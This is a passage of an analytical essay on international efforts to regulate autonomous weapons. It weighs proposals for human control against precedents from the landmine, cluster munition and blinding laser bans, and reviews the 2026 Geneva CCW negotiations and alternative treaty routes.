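Sauer wants states to accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than ban a category of weapons, because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions. States would work out what the duty requires in each setting. A frigate's defences could fire by themselves at incoming missiles for short periods in open water, but a person who understood the situation would have to trigger every shell fired by a tank in a city. The duty would not go out of date as the technology changed. It could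 also cover hasty approvals, such as the 20-second reviews in Gaza, which a ban on autonomous weapons would miss.

Sauer admits that no single standard of control fits every case, and this is the weakest point of his proposal. States have tried before to allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Scharre and Lamberth report that such limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime. A commander under attack would have strong reason to decide that his own case was permitted.

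*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. Others would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. These rules would barely restrict a navy that wants to shoot down missiles, and "no autonomous attacks on people" is about as clear as a rule on this subject can be. But the limits on the remaining weapons would depend on circumstances, as Sauer's do. The ban on attacking people would also not cover a drone that targets trucks and kills their drivers, or two swarms that attack only each other's ships.

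Scharre and Horowitz doubt that a comprehensive treaty can work. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a February 2026 piece in which Horowitz warned that the UN talks risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. Only 35 of 85 countries signed it. Scharre and Lamberth compare banning all military AI to promising, in the late nineteenth century, to fight without industry. They would seek narrow limits on the most dangerous uses, or rules of conduct.

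One of their suggestions is to regulate what other states can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could prohibit all small armed drones, however simple the software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But such a rule forbids many weapons under human control in order to catch a few that are not, and neither Ukraine nor Russia would give up its small drones. The major military powers refused to sign even a declaration at the summit in Spain, which suggests that more modest rules would also be hard to agree on.

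### What has made arms control work

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a limit on a weapon and whether they can keep it. Whether they want one depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk to stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that had them kept them because they are so valuable, while most states gave up gas. Whether states can keep a limit depends on whether the line is clear, whether they can obey it in war, whether they can tell if others are obeying it, and how many countries have to take part.

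Whether an arms control agreement was legally binding mattered very little. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet the United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in anti-satellite weapons without signing anything. Fear of retaliation mattered much more. Germany used poison gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. This history weakens the case for campaigners putting most of their effort into making an agreement legally binding.

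The number of countries in a treaty affects how likely they all are to comply. If each country independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, two countries would both comply about 90 percent of the time. Thirty countries, roughly the number that Altmann says produce or develop armed drones, would all comply only 21 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because countries watch one another and a treaty can survive a few violations. Still, the Cold War treaties between two superpowers had an advantage over a treaty on cheap drones, which would need many more countries to comply.

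The study has limits as a forecasting tool. Scharre and Lamberth took their criteria partly from earlier scholars and refined them on the same history the criteria are meant to explain, so a good fit proves little. Their verdicts are also imprecise. They call the ban on cluster munitions less successful than the ban on mines in the text, but their summary table lists both as "generally successful, with some exceptions".

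### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Many armed forces could build such a weapon, but none has fielded one. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to how narrow the ban is. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which gives them much of the same benefit.

States first tried to constrain mines in 1980, when they agreed on rules about where armies could lay them and how to mark or record minefields. Many armies ignored the rules, and some used mines deliberately against civilians. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Because a few governments could block a complete ban within the CCW, campaigners pushed for one outside it, and 122 states signed it in 1997. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more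 than 53 million mines from their arsenals. The contrast between the two attempts is the best evidence that a flat prohibition works better than rules for careful use.

The mine ban has since weakened. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left. Poland's withdrawal took effect last, in February 2026. Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty until the war ends, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Finland cited its deteriorating security. In October, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) described Finnish moves to restart production.

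Five departures are few for a treaty of this size, but all five states border Russia. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that after the Cold War many governments may have felt they were giving up a weapon they weren't using. The withdrawals fit that explanation well, because the states that left had come to think they might need mines. Most other members have not yet been in that position.

Cluster munitions kill civilians mainly because some bomblets fail to explode when they land. During the Kosovo war, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 bomblets. At the official failure rate of 5 percent, about 19,000 would have remained unexploded on the ground. In 2008, 94 states signed a ban, and 123 had joined by 2022. No member had used the weapons by then, and 29 countries had destroyed their stocks. But Syria and Saudi Arabia, which had not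 joined, used them, and Wan and colleagues note that Russia and Ukraine have used them openly. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

### How autonomous weapons compare

The results in the table broadly follow Scharre and Lamberth, with the recent withdrawals added. The other entries are rough judgments.

| Limit | Military value | Clear line | Violations visible to others | In use before the limit | Result |
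|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since dazzling lasers stay legal | Yes | Yes, from the injuries | No | Success |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, but high on a threatened border | Yes, with fine print | Usually, because mines stay in the ground | Very widely | Mostly a success, now losing members |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Moderate | Yes, with more fine print | Usually, because bomblets remain | Yes | Partial success |
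| Bombing of undefended cities, 1907 | High | No, it depended on the city's defences | Yes | Hardly | Failure |
| Submarine warfare, 1930 and 1936 | High | No, it depended on the circumstances | Yes | Yes | Failure |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Only for some proposals | Rarely | Some kinds | None yet |

The military value of autonomy is the strongest reason for pessimism about constraining it. Sauer describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche and thinks other weapons could at least partly replace mines and cluster munitions. Autonomy has no such substitute. It lets weapons work without a radio link, react faster than any operator and attack in numbers too large for a crew to control. Both armies in Ukraine have already learned from jamming that relying on a radio link is a weakness.

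Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. A drone that chooses its own target inflicts the same wounds as a drone with a pilot. Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth build on, found that weapons are hard to ban if military doctors already know how to treat the wounds. The objection to autonomous weapons is mostly moral, and many people share it. In a 2018 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 percent of respondents worldwide opposed the weapons, including 52 percent in the United States, 59 percent in China and 60 percent in Russia. The campaign had an interest in the result, though. And in the history that Scharre and Lamberth review, public opinion helps arms control but rarely decides whether it succeeds.

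A ban on autonomous attacks on people could draw a clear line, much like the simple bans that have succeeded, though it would need lengthy legal definitions. Limits on the area or duration of an attack look more like the failed rules for submarines.

Autonomous weapons differ most from the earlier cases in how easily states can hide a violation. Everyone could see that a submarine had sunk a ship or that bombers had burned a city, so those limits did not fail for lack of evidence. States would be just as tempted to break a rule on autonomy in wartime, and other states often could not tell that they had. Sealed records and wreckage could provide some of the missing evidence, but researchers have not yet shown that they can provide enough.

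### How many treaties have inspectors

Many agreements have no inspectors. Wan and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in their study by how much oversight each provides. Agreements in the top group let an independent body check what states declare. In the second group, states only report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The bottom group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has none of these measures.

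This analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, for which about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with data from Uppsala University. It is a quick count and should carry less weight than a peer-reviewed study. In one heading, the figure is given as 40 percent of "all regulated weapons" lacking oversight, but it is a share of agreements, so an agreement about a few border fortifications and one about thousands of nuclear warheads would each count once.

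The count also doesn't measure whether states complied. Wan and colleagues call agreements without oversight fragile. Some were, but Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as successes, though neither has formal verification. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had inspectors, and Russia violated it anyway. Governments have often accepted treaties without inspectors, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. That precedent is least reassuring when violations are hard to see from outside, as they usually are with autonomy.

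States concluded 17 verified agreements in the 1990s, when relations between the major powers were unusually good, but none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. This decline reflects politics more than technology, and better glass boxes would not restore those relations.

### The objection that it is too late

Supporters of a treaty now describe autonomous weapons as existing technology. The ICRC, for example, calls them "already a reality". In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations urge governments to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice, though an opponent could argue that they are already entrenched.

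States have controlled weapons that armies had already used. Armies used gas in the First World War, and most kept it off the battlefield in the Second. States banned mines when tens of millions of them were already in the ground. Using a weapon can even help the campaign against it, because people may not grasp how bad it is until they see what it does, as happened with gas and nuclear weapons. So Altmann's opportunity could return if states miss it, but that is a grim reason to wait, since many people would die first.

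The ICRC prefers to cite blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had fielded them. That precedent does not suit weapons that the same paper describes as spreading fast. Mines are a closer match, and they show that states can give up a widely used weapon and that some will return to it when they feel threatened. A government that had renounced autonomous attack might need only a software update to resume it, whereas Finland needs factories to make its mines again.

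How late it is to constrain autonomous weapons depends on the weapon. The objection that it is too late is close to right for terminal guidance, which crews have used in thousands of strikes. An army without it would lose many drones to jamming, so a treaty is unlikely to remove it. There is also less reason to try, because a person still picks the target. Homing missiles such as the AMRAAM have been in service for decades, and most proposals would leave them alone or limit them lightly.

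The objection that it is too late depends on the weapon, and it is much weaker for weapons that search an area for people to attack. Only a few reports from Ukraine describe attacks without human approval, and no army is known to depend on such weapons. This is still roughly the situation in which both Altmann and Scharre and Lamberth think states find it easiest to agree. It may not last, because target-search software has so much in common with terminal guidance. Altmann's estimate of a few years seems reasonable.

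### A treaty without the major powers

In November 2026 about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, which requires consensus. Wan and colleagues recommend this method, which a group of states used to produce the cluster munitions treaty. Those states agreed on the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and gave campaigners a seat in the talks. There might be enough interest to do this again, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

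Such a treaty would probably restrain the states outside it a little. The United States never joined the mine ban, but in 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and it also changed its policy on cluster munitions. Russia joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. States outside a treaty seem to respond to a stigma when they lose little by complying, and to ignore it in a war they badly want to win. Rebecca Crootof, another scholar Scharre and Lamberth rely on, argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it.

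The members would restrain themselves, which could protect civilians in the wars they fight. Some countries that produce armed drones might stop selling autonomous versions. Hiebert also hopes that middle powers can keep a set of rules ready for when the military powers see their value. That takes little effort and may prove useful, though he offers no evidence that the military powers will change their minds.

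Altmann and Sauer fear an accidental war between China and the United States, and a treaty without those two countries would do almost nothing to prevent it. An agreement between the two governments alone, even an informal one to keep swarms away from each other's ships, would do more for stability than a ban with 120 other members. Another advantage is that it would need only two parties, as the treaties between Washington and Moscow did, although other countries would soon be able to field their own swarms.

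States on Russia's border kept to the landmine treaty for years while Russia stayed outside it, and left when they came to see Russia as a serious threat. A country that had renounced autonomous weapons would face the same choice if its neighbour were building them, but with less warning, because it could not count the neighbour's software.

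## The Geneva negotiations and the 2026 decision

Governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether to renounce autonomous weapons, under rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that let any one of them block the others. By late 2026, most of the convention's 128 parties wanted to negotiate a treaty. At that year's review conference, the parties agreed to two more years of talks but did not decide whether the result will be binding.

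### Talks by consensus

The talks began with informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which states created the GGE. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2018, according to the working papers listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 2019 the states agreed on non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes the 2021 review conference, where Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits. The states sent the subject back to the experts, and a campaigner called the CCW a dead end.

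In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore work on a text before agreeing whether it would become a treaty, a declaration or something else. This kept Austria and the United States working on the same draft, but it left the choice of form, the hardest question, until the end.

The group had never had a three-year mandate before, according to the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But it met formally for only 30 days in that time, or about 84 minutes per party at the usual six hours a day. Delegates didn't always use the time well. With three days left, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them to speak only if they had something to add, because "we keep repeating things" (United Nations' *6th Meeting*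 (2026)).

The consensus rule also covers procedure, so a government can delay a meeting without mentioning weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which was scheduled for three days, shortened to one, and lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and took only administrative decisions.

The rule gives the most reluctant government the most influence, especially near a deadline, because a state that never wanted a text loses much less if it fails on the last night than states that have worked on it for three years. Varella (2024) complained of minority rule in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* before the group was halfway through its mandate. In September 2026, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were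 gone, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Consensus does keep Russia, the United States and China in the talks, and a text that they accept has some chance of restraining them.

### What the experts agreed in September

The GGE adopted its final report, which UNODA lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the talks actually ended in the early hours of 5 September. The elements begin with the disputed characterisation of an autonomous weapon, then cover humanitarian law and the related prohibitions, human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility.

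The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 already contained the main prohibitions. Under it, states may never use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as that law requires, or direct one at civilians. They should also not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. A July 2026 draft still had a block of prohibitions, including the one on unpredictable effects, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

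Most of this repeats existing law, but the rule on effects is more useful. A crew that sends a drone to search for trucks 200 kilometres away can hardly anticipate who will be standing near the truck it picks. A commander who took the rule seriously would have to shorten the search or narrow the area. But a less careful commander could argue that humanitarian law doesn't require this, and the text leaves that question to each state.

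The ICRC asked for two additions in August so that the text would do more than restate existing law. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that match targets to a profile of a person. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because the status of other objects can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but a weapon that strikes the bus after it has returned to civilian use kills passengers. After the November conference, the ICRC was still asking for a ban on weapons that directly target people.

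The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission without human involvement, for instance by learning during the operation, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also called for measures to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons, so these measures would not have applied to the target lists in Gaza or Minab.

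Delegates argued until the last week about whether to keep the concept of human control. One said that the text had to include it to make it possible to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime (United Nations). Human Rights Watch says that the adopted text affirms the need for human control and judgement. However, the chair and Türkiye's delegate both referred to "control and human judgment", and this word order no longer makes clear that a person has to do the controlling. Türkiye also stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It reads them as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand (United Nations).

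According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others succeeded in having several parts of the earlier drafts removed. The adopted text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons or to ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law rather than all international law. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had required all four, and Mexico's delegate welcomed three of them as late as 2 September, two days before the group adopted its report.

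The loss of traceability matters for verification. If engineers cannot trace how a drone's software selected a target, even an army that wants to know why its weapon hit a bus may be unable to find out whether the software mistook it for a truck.

The December draft contained no verification between states and provided for no inspections, declarations of weapons or treaty organisation. States would have to investigate and report incidents through "effective internal mechanisms", so each army would examine itself. They could also exchange information about their legal reviews of new weapons, but only voluntarily. The chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions no outside checks either, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. This text does not include the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. Governments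 may have put off verification because they had not yet agreed on a treaty to verify, but developing it for a later treaty would take time.

### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty arrived in Geneva in a strong position. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By early September, Human Rights Watch reported 76 states, of which 70 were parties. Those 70 made up about 55 percent of the CCW's membership, enough to start negotiations if the rules had allowed majority voting.

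Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to allow one year for the negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). About 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Geo News. Ukraine's army wants AI in every drone at the front, but the country supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that cited The Guardian.

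The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that humanitarian law already applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions in advance, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that people should control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States had told the 2021 conference that a non-binding text would help clarify the law and promote responsible behaviour. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons. China had asked in September only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

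Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons. Stop Killer Robots complained that states had shut campaigners and observers out of many of the discussions. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

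Under the compromise, the GGE will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Anews, the instrument will cover how humanitarian law is applied and implemented for autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. But the group will need consensus again in 2028, and a government that refused to negotiate a binding protocol in 2026 can refuse to recommend one then. The focus on humanitarian law is also a problem for arms controllers, because that law deals with conduct once a war has begun. A rule that keeps two navies' swarms apart in a crisis is meant to prevent a war, so it could enter the instrument only as one of the "other possible measures".

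### An achievement or a delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the outcome could also be seen as a disappointment, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She urged governments to make the instrument as strong as possible and to start work as early as the following Monday (Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

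The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay puts civilians at risk.

Other arms control advocates reacted much like the campaigners. Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher at MIT who founded the Future of Life Institute, said governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

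A diplomat who attended gave Agence France-Presse a more measured assessment, saying that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol and the new mandate was short, but a protocol was still possible. That seems fair. The critics are right that nothing in the decision makes Russia or the United States more likely to agree in 2028. Nakamitsu's optimism depends on one of them changing its position, or on both accepting a text too weak to constrain them.

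### A treaty through the General Assembly

Governments that don't want to wait could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. In 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

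These majorities are larger than the support for a treaty in Geneva. At least 35 of the 163 states were not parties to the CCW, which has only 128. A vote for a resolution also commits a government to very little, and "an instrument" need not be binding. November's figure of about 100 is a better guide to how many governments want a treaty, although saying so at a conference is a much smaller commitment than ratifying one.

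The Assembly could also consider more than humanitarian law. It held informal consultations in New York in May 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists separate sessions on security and ethics. If a majority voted to call a negotiating conference, states could adopt a treaty there without unanimity. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days.

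### A treaty among willing states

The second alternative is the process states used to ban cluster munitions. The CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument on them. It also failed to produce a protocol on anti-vehicle mines after five years of work, which Austria's delegate noted with concern, according to the UN record. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. They worked on drafts in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the final text in Dublin in May 2008. States had to endorse the goal before they could participate with full rights in Dublin, which prevented opponents from deleting paragraphs during the negotiations. The CCW continued its own talks on cluster munitions until 2011 but never agreed on a protocol.

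A credible threat to negotiate a treaty elsewhere might also help supporters get a stronger text inside the CCW. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government values a strong CCW protocol at 10, a weak text at 4 and no text at 0. A country that can block any agreement will offer the weak text, and the government will accept it because it is better than nothing. If the government could instead get a treaty outside the CCW that it values at 6, it would refuse the weak text, and its opponents would have to offer a stronger one or let the government pursue the outside treaty.

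Russia seems to oppose moving the talks out of the CCW, since its delegate said in September that discussing the weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive". But the threat to move them is weak at the moment. An outside treaty may be worth less to a government that cares mainly about the military powers, because they would not join it. Britain told the same meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject, and Türkiye also wants the talks to stay there. Norway had the support of 46 governments in 2007, when it started talks on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Many more say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they have said so mostly in the CCW, and it isn't clear how many would follow Austria or Brazil out of it.

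The new mandate makes it harder to justify leaving the Geneva talks before 2028, because governments that prefer to wait can point out that the experts are still working. If supporters wait for the GGE's recommendation, then start their own process and move as quickly as Norway did, they would have a text in about 2030. That would be six years after Altmann warned that the chance might pass within a few years.
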